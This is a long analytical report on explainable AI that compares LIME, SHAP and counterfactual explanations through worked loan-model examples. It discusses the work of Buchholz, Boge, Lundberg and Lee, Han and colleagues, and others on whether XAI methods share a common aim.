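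Boge and Mosig argue that XAI outputs can help scientists understand real phenomena if researchers embed them suitably in their work, but they do not claim that the outputs are typically explanations themselves. They also argue that researchers should make the outputs, or the explanations they lead to, testable. The suspicion about asthma is testable, because one could check how quickly hospitals treated each group and whether the difference in deaths disappears among patients who waited equally long. Without such a test, the weight is just as compatible with the idea that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

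They use the history of scurvy to show what an explanation adds to a remedy that works. The British navy gave its sailors a daily ration of lemons from 1797, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, partly because people boiled the juice or stored it in copper. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and made a cheap synthetic remedy possible. A bare counterfactual is like the lemon ration, in that the applicant who changed jobs to reach an income of 45 knew what should have worked but not why it could fail.

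Buchholz's general aim covers only the narrow sense, because it mentions explanations of ML methods and not of pneumonia. Boge and Mosig also give a reason to loosen its wording. They find a many-to-many relation between XAI methods and philosophers' types of explanation, so one saliency map might help someone discover either a mechanism or a law. A method can therefore contribute to several types of explanation without producing any of them by itself.

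### Does the epistemic conception remove the ambiguity?

Buchholz avoids taking sides between theories of explanation by relying on what the philosopher Wesley Salmon called the epistemic conception. Buchholz describes this conception as focusing on the relation between an explanation and the person who asks for, constructs or receives it.

Salmon, who also proposed the causal-mechanical account, contrasts this conception with two others. On the modal conception, an explanation shows that an event had to happen. On the ontic conception, it shows how the event fits into the regularities or mechanisms of the world. In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, Salmon endorses the ontic conception. One reason to prefer it is that physicists know the statistical laws that govern a radioactive atom's decay, even though its decay at a certain moment may be so improbable that nobody could have expected it.

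He also divides the epistemic conception into three versions. On the inferential version, which is Hempel's, an explanation is an argument that the event was to be expected. On the erotetic version, an explanation is an answer to a question, which for van Fraassen is always a why-question. The information-theoretic version measures how much information a theory transmits, but its best-known form evaluates laws and theories rather than explanations of single events, so it is of little help with one applicant's refusal.

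The inferential and erotetic versions give different results for Model B. LIME's flat line supports a valid argument: the model refuses everyone with an income between 25 and 35, the applicant's income is 30, and so it refuses her. The counterfactual doesn't support such an argument, because the model's decision at 45 doesn't entail anything about its decision at 30. But if she asks why the bank refused her *rather than* approving her, the flat line is useless, while the counterfactual at least points to her income. The table compares these results with those of two other standards.

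| Standard | LIME's flat line | "45 would have been enough" | The printed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential: shows that the refusal was to be expected | yes, if the local rule counts as a law | no | yes, if the rule counts as a law |
| Erotetic: says why she got a refusal rather than an approval | no | partly | yes |
| Manipulationist: gives a rule that covers another outcome | no | no | yes |
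| Buchholz's stipulation: is the output of an XAI technique | yes | yes | no |

So adopting the epistemic conception does not settle whether LIME's weights and a counterfactual are explanations in the same sense. The conception also does not always involve a particular person's needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes Hempel's theory as dealing only in logical form, and an argument's validity does not depend on who reads it. Buchholz's emphasis on what a stakeholder can use is closer to the erotetic version, and much of that emphasis is his own addition.

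A defender of the shared aim can still reply that the outputs only need one thing in common: somebody produced them to affect what a person believes, knows or understands. There is good evidence of this intention for LIME and counterfactuals. Sharing that intention is enough to make "explanation" a general word like "vehicle" rather than an ambiguous one like "bank", so the ambiguity objection does not refute the shared aim.

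However, the reply does not settle what a person has to learn before the refusal counts as explained to her. For Buchholz, this depends largely on the stakeholder's needs and background knowledge. An applicant who wanted to know what income would have been enough could then call the figure of 45 an explanation, while a regulator who wanted to know how the bank treats debt could deny that the same figure explained anything.

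## Do the methods compute the same thing?

If LIME and the counterfactual search were versions of one calculation, that would be some evidence that they share an aim. The evidence would be indirect, because different methods can serve the same purpose, as mercury and infrared thermometers do, and the same calculation can serve different purposes, as when a teacher averages marks and a farmer averages rainfall. Several researchers have tried to unify XAI methods mathematically. For each attempt, we need to know which methods it covers and whether the people who developed those methods wanted the feature the methods are said to share.

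### One additive form

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation of a prediction as a small model in its own right. They noticed that six existing methods use small models of the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ z′ᵢ

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i has its actual value and 0 if it is missing, which usually means the program has replaced it with a neutral value, such as an average. The number φᵢ is the credit feature i gets, and φ₀ is the output when every feature is missing. LIME has this form, and so does DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's output with its output for a reference input and passes the difference back through the layers. The other four are layer-wise relevance propagation, which is DeepLIFT with a particular reference, and three methods based on Shapley values.

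Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order in which the members could join. In one of Lundberg and Lee's examples, a sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. For the patient with both, the fever raises the score by 5 if it comes first and lowers it by 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1. The cough's value is also 1, and the two values add up to the score of 2.

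Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only numbers of the additive form with three properties:

- Local accuracy: the numbers add up to the model's output for the input.
- Missingness: a missing feature gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its number does not fall.

LIME as Ribeiro and colleagues designed it does not give Shapley values, but the same regression does if one drops the penalty for complexity and weights the altered copies differently. With M features, of which a copy keeps |z′|, the new weight is

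π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose |z′| features out of M. With four features, a copy that keeps three of them has a weight of 0.25, a copy that keeps two has 0.125, and a copy that keeps only one has 0.25 again. LIME would give that last copy the least weight of the three, because it is the furthest from the original input. Lundberg and Lee call the new method Kernel SHAP, and SHAP is their name for the whole approach.

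They take the theorem as a strong reason for all additive methods to use Shapley values, and they say that other methods violate the properties unintentionally. This assumes that the developers of those methods wanted the properties. The line fitted to Model B for incomes from 10 to 50 lacks local accuracy, because its value for the applicant differs from the model's output. That is a defect if the weights are supposed to account for her score, but not if the line is supposed to be as close as possible to the model over the whole range, which is nearer to what LIME's developers wanted. The additive form therefore shows that the six methods all produce a list of credits, but not that they all estimate the same credits.

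### Approximating the model nearby

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, start from the complaint that post hoc methods lack "a common foundational goal". They show that eight of these methods solve a problem of the same form:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

The input is x₀, and ξ is a random disturbance that turns it into a nearby input. The loss ℓ measures how far the simple function g is from the model f on that nearby input, and E is the average over all disturbances. All eight methods use a linear g but differ in how they disturb the input and in what g has to match.

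| Method | How it disturbs the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | adds random noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | adds random noise | slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | adds noise that shrinks to nothing | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | multiplies the input by a factor between 0 and 1 | slopes |
| Gradient × Input | multiplies it by a factor that approaches 1 | slopes |
| LIME | switches features off, favouring copies close to the input | outputs |
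| Kernel SHAP | switches features off, with the Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | switches off one feature at a time | changes in output |

C-LIME is the version of LIME without bins that the examples with Model A and Model B have mostly used.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any function in G can achieve over all possible inputs. Then for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least d(f, G). Model B's output jumps from 0 to 1 at an income of 45, and a line cannot jump, so every line is wrong by at least a half somewhere near 45, which makes d(f, G) 0.25 with squared error. The flat line that fits incomes from 25 to 35 perfectly is wrong by 1 for everyone with an income of 45 or more. For Model A's log-odds, one line is right everywhere,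 so d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

Han and colleagues summarise the theorem as saying that no method is best in every neighbourhood. The theorem itself shows only that every explanation does badly in some neighbourhood, and leaves open whether a different one would do better there. But Model B supports the summary directly, because its best line is flat at 0 for incomes from 25 to 35 and flat at 1 for incomes from 50 to 60, so no single line is best in both ranges.

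Their experiments support this. They trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy and explained its predictions for 100 test cases. Then they altered the features that each method had ranked as least important, since this should hardly change the prediction. When they set these features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. So the choice of test can determine which methods rank highest.

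This is weak evidence of a shared aim. SmoothGrad averages the slopes of the model at many noisy copies of an input. An average is the value with the smallest total squared distance from the values averaged, so any method that averages also minimises an error of some kind. SmoothGrad approximates the model in this sense, but that doesn't show that its developers were trying to approximate anything. Han and colleagues themselves say that some methods came from game theory and others from a wish for clean pictures. They propose function approximation as a principled goal that the field should adopt.

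The two unifications also differ in which methods they include. Lundberg and Lee include DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Han and colleagues exclude both because they can give different attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input, so they cannot be approximating the function the networks compute. Even LIME fits awkwardly, because Han and colleagues require f and g to take the same inputs, and they note that LIME breaks this rule when it uses binary inputs to explain a model that takes continuous ones.

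Counterfactuals fit neither scheme. Lundberg and Lee's scheme requires a credit for each feature, and a counterfactual such as "an income of 45 would have been enough" gives none. Han and colleagues' scheme requires a search through simple functions for one that imitates the model, but a counterfactual search looks through inputs and never constructs such a function. They studied only methods that score features and did not claim to cover counterfactuals. So the best-known mathematical unifications leave out one of the two techniques this report compares.

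### Necessity and sufficiency

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, do cover both. Their subtitle, *Different Means to the Same End*, could be Buchholz's. They draw on the theory of actual causality, which is about what caused a particular event, and propose that a good explanation should cite feature values that are both necessary and sufficient for the model's output:

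- Necessity (α): change only this feature and keep the others as they are. How often does the output change?
- Sufficiency (β): keep this feature as it is and change the others. How often does the output stay the same?

This example uses the applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10, and assumes that all incomes from 0 to 60 and all debts from 0 to 20 are equally likely. If her debts stay at 10, Model A approves her at incomes of 45 or more. These are a quarter of all incomes, so her income has a necessity of 25 per cent. If her income stays at 30, the model approves her at debts of 4 or less. These are a fifth of all debts, so her debts have a necessity of 20 per cent. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

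| | Model A: income | Model A: debt | Model B: income | Model B: debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 25% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Sufficiency | 80% | 75% | 100% | 75% |

The last figure is 75 per cent even though Model B ignores debt, because Model B refuses three quarters of these applicants anyway, so holding her debts at 10 "preserves" the refusal 75 per cent of the time. Subtracting the sufficiency of some other value of the same feature removes this effect. For debt under Model B, this gives 75 − 75 = 0. Mothilal and colleagues interpret LIME as estimating a difference of this kind, using only samples near the input. This interpretation also fits LIME's zero weight on income under Model B, since every income from 25 to 35 is fully sufficient for refusal and the difference is 100 − 100 = 0.

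On this reading, attribution methods focus on sufficiency and counterfactuals on necessity. The two can rank features differently even for a very simple model. In one of the paper's examples, both features equal 1, and the model returns 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. LIME and SHAP assign most of the importance to x₁, but lowering x₂ alone to 0.49 changes the output, as does lowering x₁ alone to 0.88.

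Mothilal and colleagues tested how far the methods agree, using three data sets about incomes and loans: Adult-Income and LendingClub, with eight features each, and German-Credit, with 20. They used LIME, SHAP, Wachter and colleagues' search, and DiCE, a search that returns several counterfactuals and favors ones that differ from one another. For 200 inputs from each data set, they tested whether the searches could find counterfactuals by changing only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP had ranked highest.

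On German-Credit, changing just one of the top three features changed the model's prediction at most half of the time, and often less than 30 per cent of the time. Changing the 17 features outside the top three almost always changed it. That comparison is uneven because it sets one feature against 17, but even changing all of the top three together was not always enough. The top features were not sufficient for the prediction either. On Adult-Income and German-Credit, the searches found counterfactuals almost every time with a top feature held fixed, so the measured sufficiency was close to zero.

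LendingClub was the exception, because the lender had condensed much of what it knew about each borrower into a single grade. LIME ranked the grade first for 98 per cent of inputs and SHAP for 73 per cent. Changing the grade was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, although its sufficiency stayed below 20 per cent with DiCE.

They also turned counterfactuals into an attribution method by counting how often each feature changed. On German-Credit, the two features that DiCE changed most ranked 13th and 18th under LIME, and the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP stayed below 0.25 and was sometimes negative. Wachter and colleagues' search, the other counterfactual method, agreed with DiCE even less than with LIME and SHAP. Differences in aim can hardly explain this, because both counterfactual methods look for the same sort of thing.

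The differences were largest for a network that used 222 features to predict whether a hospital would admit an emergency patient. The LIME and SHAP results had almost no correlation. LIME gave the most importance to patients' complaints, SHAP to demographic features such as race and insurance status, and DiCE to the measurements that nurses take on arrival. Someone who used only LIME might conclude that the model was fair, but SHAP or DiCE would have led them to ask about demographics.

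Mothilal and colleagues say that these differences are "not a critique to either method" and recommend using several methods together. The "same end" in their subtitle is therefore an ideal explanation, of which each technique supplies a part. This ideal is useful, and it shows that one can state a mathematical goal that LIME and counterfactuals both partly serve. But Mothilal and colleagues stated that goal themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues did not set out to measure sufficiency, and both techniques could also partly serve many other goals.

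Later work has extended the idea but has not settled on one version. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) proposes a framework that includes logical, probabilistic and causal interpretations of necessity and sufficiency as special cases. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a result showing that each term in a Shapley value measures how sufficient a feature is when added to a particular set of other features. This supports the link between SHAP and sufficiency, but a Shapley value averages over many such sets, so it does not show whether the feature would have been enough when added to any particular one.

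### How often attribution methods disagree

Even methods that all score features often give different scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used such methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists usually meant that the methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them different signs. All but one thought that the scores themselves were not comparable between methods.

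Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of explanation a ∩ top k of explanation b| / k

Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The remaining two measures compare the order of all features, or of a set the user chooses.

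"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compares six of the methods in Han and colleagues' table on models for tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, signed rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. Results for images were mixed. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both score patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

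The participants in a second study, who were researchers and data scientists, compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, they either used a rule of thumb, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

On COMPAS, Vanilla Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. Han and colleagues' theory explains this pattern. They show that, for a linear model, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients return the model's weights, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the value of its feature.

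### When does one of them have to be wrong?

In Model A, for example, the log-odds are 0.2 × income − 0.5 × debt − 4. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 40 and debts of 10. Lundberg and Lee show that, for linear models with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

| What the numbers measure | Income | Debt | Top feature |
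|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one more thousand (Vanilla Gradients) | 0.2 | −0.5 | debt |
| Contribution compared with having no income and no debt (Gradient × Input) | 6 | −5 | income |
| Contribution compared with the average applicant (SHAP) | −2 | 0 | income |

The methods disagree about the top feature and about whether the applicant's income counts for or against her. A data scientist in Krishna and colleagues' study gave a very similar example of clear disagreement, in which bankruptcy counted towards a refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Yet every number in the table is correct. An income of 30 raises her score compared with having no income and lowers it compared with having an average one. Her debts get a SHAP value of zero because they are average, although paying off 6 thousand would get her the loan.

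Two methods conflict only if they measure the same thing. If two runs of LIME with identical settings give the applicant's income different weights, at least one is inaccurate, probably because it used too few samples. But if a narrow LIME fit and a wide one give different weights for Model B, each can be right about its own range. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states this as a rule: disagreement is informative only if the methods share, among other things, a baseline and a way of altering the input. The most commonly reported disagreements are between methods that don't meet this condition, and the paper says of such methods that "it would be strange if they agreed". *GRANITE* (2026) also starts by fixing the kind of influence the explanations measure. It then counts them as disagreeing only if they treat missing features or interactions between features differently, and looks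 for regions of the data where they agree.

Buchholz expects methods to differ when their topics do, but his topics are much coarser than the differences in the table. He lists LIME's topic as predictions in one part of the data, and SHAP would presumably get the same entry, with the same stakeholders and goal. To separate the three rows, a topic would have to include the baseline and the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues point out that once somebody has specified the neighbourhood, the best explanation is by definition the one the matching method computes. The topic would then explain the choice of method only if somebody had an independent reason to care about that neighbourhood. The applicant might, if she wants to know how she compares with the average. Krishna and colleagues' data scientists apparently did not, because they ran several methods on one prediction and hoped for, in one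 participant's words, "consistent insights". They had one question, about which features matter most, but it was so vague that the methods did not all address the same version of it.

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose that explanations are more trustworthy if different methods produce the same ones. They add that all the methods may still be wrong together, so each should first give consistent results by itself. Their proposal assumes that independent methods are unlikely to share an error. The unifications matter here because methods that carry out nearly the same calculation are not independent. When Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients agree about a linear model, the agreement follows from algebra, so the second result adds no support to the first.

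Recent work has found further sources of disagreement. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies how a single method's results change with the way it hides parts of an image, using models that detect floods in radar images. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps the method fixed and changes the model. It reports that models with matching predictions can get different SHAP values. These values can both be correct, since two models can reach the same predictions in different ways, but a reader would be wrong to take either model's values as facts about the world.

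Researchers also differ on whether to reduce disagreement between methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them. That may make the explanations less confusing, but it changes the model without showing which method was right about the old one. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight and offers a visual tool for comparing explanations. Comparison is more useful for the applicant, who learns more about Model A from seeing the three rows side by side, with their meanings, than from seeing any one of them.

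### A weight on an uninformative feature

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, argue that the popular methods can mislead even when they agree. Their simplest example, with one sign changed, has two features:

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

Suppose a model has to predict y from two features, x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance unrelated to y. The model x₁ − x₂ predicts y perfectly because the disturbance cancels out. It gives x₂ a weight of −1, although x₂ on its own carries no information about y. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor.

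Haufe and colleagues illustrate suppressors with blood pressure. Suppose a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age, and blood pressure also rises with age. Let x₁ be a patient's blood pressure, x₂ the part due to age, and y the rest, all measured as differences from the average. For a patient with x₁ = 30 and x₂ = 20, the model correctly returns y = 30 − 20 = 10.

Methods that return slopes give 1 and −1. SHAP gives 30 and −20 if it treats the features as independent, as most software does for convenience. Lundberg and Lee's definition allows for dependence, which changes the results. Suppose that y and d are normally distributed with equal variance. Someone who knew only that x₁ was 30 would then expect y to be 15, someone who knew only x₂ would expect 0, and someone who knew both would get 10. Learning x₂ leaves the estimate unchanged if it comes first and lowers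 it by 5 if it comes second. SHAP averages the two, so x₂ gets −2.5, and x₁ gets 12.5 by the same method. The suppressor, x₂, still gets some weight, though less than when the features are treated as independent.

Counterfactuals have the same problem. Suppose a hospital flags patients with a score above 5. The search could correctly find that this patient would not have been flagged if x₂ had been 25 and x₁ had stayed at 30. But x₁ cannot stay at 30 if the effect of age increases. It would rise to 35, and the score would still be 10.

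The weight on x₂ describes the model correctly, since the formula contains x₂ and removing it would make the predictions worse. With x₁ alone, the best estimate of y is x₁/2, which for this patient gives 15 instead of 10. But the weight is misleading as a description of the data, because a doctor might conclude that age protects people from the disease. So LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can all describe this model correctly while giving a false impression of what it has learned about patients. Haufe and colleagues mention other methods, such as PatternAttribution, which give suppressors no weight in these examples. Their results for x₂ differ from LIME's, again because they address a different question.

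Haufe and colleagues would object to this division, because they argue that one can't interpret even the model without knowing how its features are related. Suppose x₁ is a household's income and x₂ is its rent, and the two are independent. The model x₁ − x₂ then computes the money left over, and a higher rent goes with a lower output. For the patients, the same formula produces an output unrelated to x₂. The weight of −1 is correct in both cases, but it subtracts an expense for the households and removes a disturbance for the patients. So "the model" can mean either the formula or the way the formula works on a particular population, and post hoc methods that look only at inputs and outputs mostly describe the formula. Choosing a model as readable as x₁ − x₂ does not avoid the problem.

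Haufe and colleagues trace the problem to how researchers develop the methods. Ribeiro and colleagues never specified which features LIME ought to highlight, so there is nothing to check its output against, and Haufe and colleagues describe the result as a loop in which "the method defines the problem it solves". Buchholz's use of "explanation" for whatever XAI techniques output is circular in the same way. The criticism is a little unfair to LIME, because its formula does specify what the fitted line has to match, so a badly fitting line counts as a failure. But it is fair about the inference from "this line fits best nearby" to "these features are why the model decided as it did". Neither LIME's formula nor the one for counterfactuals specifies what would make that second claim true.

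## Is producing explanations the aim, or a means to other aims?

Hardly anyone wants an explanation of a loan model for its own sake. The applicant wants a loan, the bank wants borrowers who repay, and a regulator wants to prevent discrimination. A locksmith and a burglar both want to open a door, but their reasons differ so much that it would be odd to say they share an aim. The same could be true of people who produce explanations, and some of their goals may not require explanations.

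### Reaching the same ends without explanations

*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarizes the philosopher Maya Krishnan's 2020 article of the same name, which questions whether interpretability deserves the attention it gets. Krishnan argues that calling a model interpretable if its users can understand it leaves open whether they should understand the prediction, the process that produced it, or the reasons that would justify it. In her view, describing the process doesn't justify the prediction. Tracing an input's path through a neural network gives no reason for the output, just as describing how someone's neurons fired gives no reason for their opinion. She also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as fairness, and recommends working on those ends directly, since there may be other ways to achieve them.

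*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) quotes a critic's complaint that researchers who focus on interpretability treat "one possible solution as the problem itself", which needlessly narrows the search for others. Suppose a regulator suspects that a bank's model treats women worse than men. The regulator could run 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men with similar finances through the model. If it approves 600 of the men and 450 of the women, the regulator has strong evidence of discrimination without using LIME weights or counterfactuals. *Open Problems* also reports the complaint that interpretability researchers often don't compare their methods with other approaches, and calls for such comparisons wherever safety is at stake.

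However, the regulator's test only covers groups that somebody has thought of. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) traces the need for explanations to "incompleteness", which means that nobody can fully specify what they want from a system. Uncertainty alone does not create this need, because engineers can calculate it, as they do when they estimate a missile's position. But nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, or every bias it might pick up from its data. A hospital that did not suspect a problem with asthma would not have tested how its pneumonia model treated asthmatic patients, but it could have noticed a negative weight on asthma. Explanations are therefore more useful for finding unexpected problems, and tests for measuring suspected ones. Krishnan can accept this, since she says her article "does not make a decisive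 case for the abandonment of the concepts".

Buchholz thinks he can accommodate Krishnan's argument with the extended aim, which adds a goal to the topic and the stakeholder. But all the instruments in the extended aim produce explanations. A regulator who followed it would look for the best explanation and might never consider comparing approval rates, which is Krishnan's worry. Buchholz's means-end principle addresses this worry better without the extended aim, because a regulator who followed the principle alone would adopt whatever furthered her end, whether or not it belonged to XAI.

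### A common route to many destinations

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) proposed a model of how explanations are supposed to help. As *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) describes it, the model has four stages:

XAI technique → information → a stakeholder's understanding → satisfaction of desiderata

Desiderata are properties that people want a system to have, such as safety, security or ease of debugging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper about the construction industry, reports that Langer and colleagues distinguish two sides of satisfying them. The substantial side is that the system has the property, and the epistemic side is that stakeholders know, or can assess, whether it does. For example, a loan model could be fair even if nobody could tell. An explanation can help a regulator find out whether the model is fair, but if it is unfair, somebody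 still has to change it.

This model unifies XAI by giving its techniques a common intermediate aim that serves many different further aims. The intermediate aim is more specific than Buchholz's general aim because every technique has to produce understanding, as Páez also proposes. LIME and counterfactual explanations can both aim at understanding even if one is used for debugging and the other for recourse.

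Each step can fail, though. LIME's zero weights for Model B gave the applicant information but did not help her understand what income she needed. A counterfactual would have told her, but that would not help if she could not earn 45 thousand. The regulator's test also shows that people can achieve some aims without following these steps. The steps also apply outside XAI. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* bases a framework for explaining computer hardware on the same conceptual model.

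### Proximate and ultimate aims

Boge accepts that XAI may have a uniform aim, but argues that this aim is only proximate. He adapts the biologist Ernst Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes. Mayr asked why a warbler had migrated on 25 August. The proximate causes included a drop in temperature and the bird's physical response to it. The ultimate causes were the lack of food in winter and the bird's genetic disposition to migrate. Similarly, someone who uses XAI may proximately aim to explain part of a model to a stakeholder, but ultimately want something completely different.

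Boge takes the proximate aim from Buchholz's refined aim. He claims that the ultimate aim varies with the context in which people use XAI, not with the individual. He argues that the ultimate aim in medicine and law has nothing to do with explanation, and that in science it is to understand phenomena rather than models.

He does not discuss Buchholz's extended aim, which already allowed for further goals, so the two agree more than it may seem. They differ mainly over what determines the goal.

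Boge's medical case comes from Kundu (2021), who reports a question put to a conference audience. Suppose you need cancer surgery and can choose between a human surgeon with a 15 per cent risk of death and a robot with a 2 per cent risk. Nobody knows how the robot works, and you may not ask it any questions. All but one person chose the human. If 100 patients made that choice, about 13 more would die than if they had chosen the robot. Boge concludes that the ultimate aim of explaining the robot would be for patients to consent to the most reliable treatment, or simply to save lives.

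The case shows that an explanation can matter for reasons other than curiosity. It doesn't show that an explanation would have persuaded the audience, because nobody asked them again after offering one. Meeting some of the robot's former patients might have persuaded them just as well.

Boge's legal example comes from Baum and colleagues (2022). A company's automated hiring system ranks an applicant, April, last and excludes her, perhaps because she is a Black woman. The worry is that nobody is responsible for this decision. If an XAI technique had shown a member of staff why the system ranked her last, that person could have borne responsibility for excluding her. Boge thinks the ultimate aim here is to locate responsibility and accountability.

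This aim is less clearly separate from explanation. The robot could save a patient who learned nothing about it, but on Baum and colleagues' view the member of staff becomes directly responsible because he has a suitable explanation, so knowing the reasons is part of what makes him responsible. Legal accountability is easier to separate from explanation, because a law could make companies liable for whatever their hiring systems do, even if nobody knows why the systems do it.

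In science, Boge thinks the ultimate aim is epistemic again, but it concerns the world. A biologist who studies a model that predicts the shapes of proteins ultimately wants to understand proteins. He describes three paths to such understanding:

- Scientists use XAI to find out how the model makes its predictions, and then study the phenomenon in the same way. For example, they may discover that the model relies on a feature they had not thought relevant.
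- Scientists use XAI to find out which variables matter, and then build a separate model that matches the predictions and also explains the phenomenon. Wetzel's search for readable formulas is one example. In another, Faucett and colleagues (2021) compared an ML model's decisions with variables inspired by physics.
- Scientists skip XAI and learn about the phenomenon directly from the model's predictions.

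The philosopher Emily Sullivan defends the direct path. She argues that our understanding is limited by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not by the model's opacity. Boge expects this path to produce much weaker understanding. A computer simulation has parts that stand for parts of the thing it simulates, but an ML model initially represents only a connection between inputs and outputs. Someone who studied its predictions might learn more about a subject without being able to say why anything in it happens. He therefore considers XAI "almost necessary" for the ultimate aim of science, but he does not say this about medicine or law.

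Scientists also use XAI to check whether a model is reliable. Boge replies that scientists want reliable predictions because they ultimately want to understand phenomena. This is plausible for a biologist who studies how proteins fold, but less so for a chemist who needs a protein's shape to design a drug. Boge could say that the chemist is really working in medicine, but that would use her aim to identify the context, when the context was supposed to determine the aim.

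### Does the aim depend on the context or the person?

Boge contrasts contexts with individuals, but Buchholz's stakeholders are types of people, such as decision-subjects. We can test whether context and stakeholder vary independently by changing one and keeping the other the same. The last column of the table contains plausible guesses.

| Person | Role | Context | What they ultimately want |
|---|---|---|---|
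| Patient | decision-subject | medicine | to recover |
| Loan applicant | decision-subject | lending | the loan |
| April | decision-subject | hiring | a fair chance of the job |
| Hiring company | executor | hiring | good staff and no lawsuits |
| Bank | creator | lending | borrowers who repay |
| Regulator | examiner | lending | no discrimination |

The patient, the loan applicant and April have the same role but want different things, so Boge is right that the role alone does not determine the ultimate aim. One person's aim can also change with the context. A doctor may use a model to treat patients in the morning and to study their disease in the afternoon.

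But the context alone does not determine the ultimate aim either. In lending, for example, the applicant, the bank and the regulator want different things. Boge says the aim in April's case is to locate responsibility, but the company might prefer that nobody be able to locate it.

*Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) reports similar differences in an industrial setting. Machine operators wanted a few simple explanations so they could check whether the system's decisions were plausible. Process engineers wanted detailed explanations and tools for analysing the whole model so they could improve production. Boge could reply that both groups ultimately want the factory to run well and differ only in their proximate aims. That is reasonable for people who work for the same firm, but one can nearly always find a shared aim by tracing people's reasons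 back far enough. The bank and the applicant both want to prosper, and so do the patient and the biologist. Boge's claim about contexts depends on where one stops, and he gives no rule for deciding that.

### When the two sides want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that it matters whether the giver and receiver of an explanation have the same interests. In cooperative contexts, such as debugging, everyone wants the most useful explanation. A loan refusal is adversarial because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, so the bank has an incentive to choose one that gives her little to challenge.

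It can do this without lying. Model A gives income a weight of 0.2 and debt a weight of −0.5, and the applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 10. Her SHAP values also depend on which reference group's averages she is compared with, and the bank chooses that group.

| Averages in the reference group | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40, debt 10 | −2 | 0 |
| Income 30, debt 4 | 0 | −3 |

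Both rows are correct. A bank that expected complaints about its income requirement could use the second row to tell her that debt was the problem.

In a similar example from Bordt and colleagues, changing the reference group moves almost all of the credit for a decision from one feature to another. The bank can also choose the technique, its settings and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a credit data set with 20 features. When they generated counterfactuals for one kind of model and tried them on another that had made the same decision, fewer than half still worked.

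A bank that misleads its applicants is a problem for the general aim. Buchholz's argument relies on the premise that people who produce explanations want to affect what somebody believes, knows or understands. The bank satisfies this premise, because it wants to affect what its applicants believe. To exclude the bank, we would have to require that it wants them to gain knowledge or understanding.

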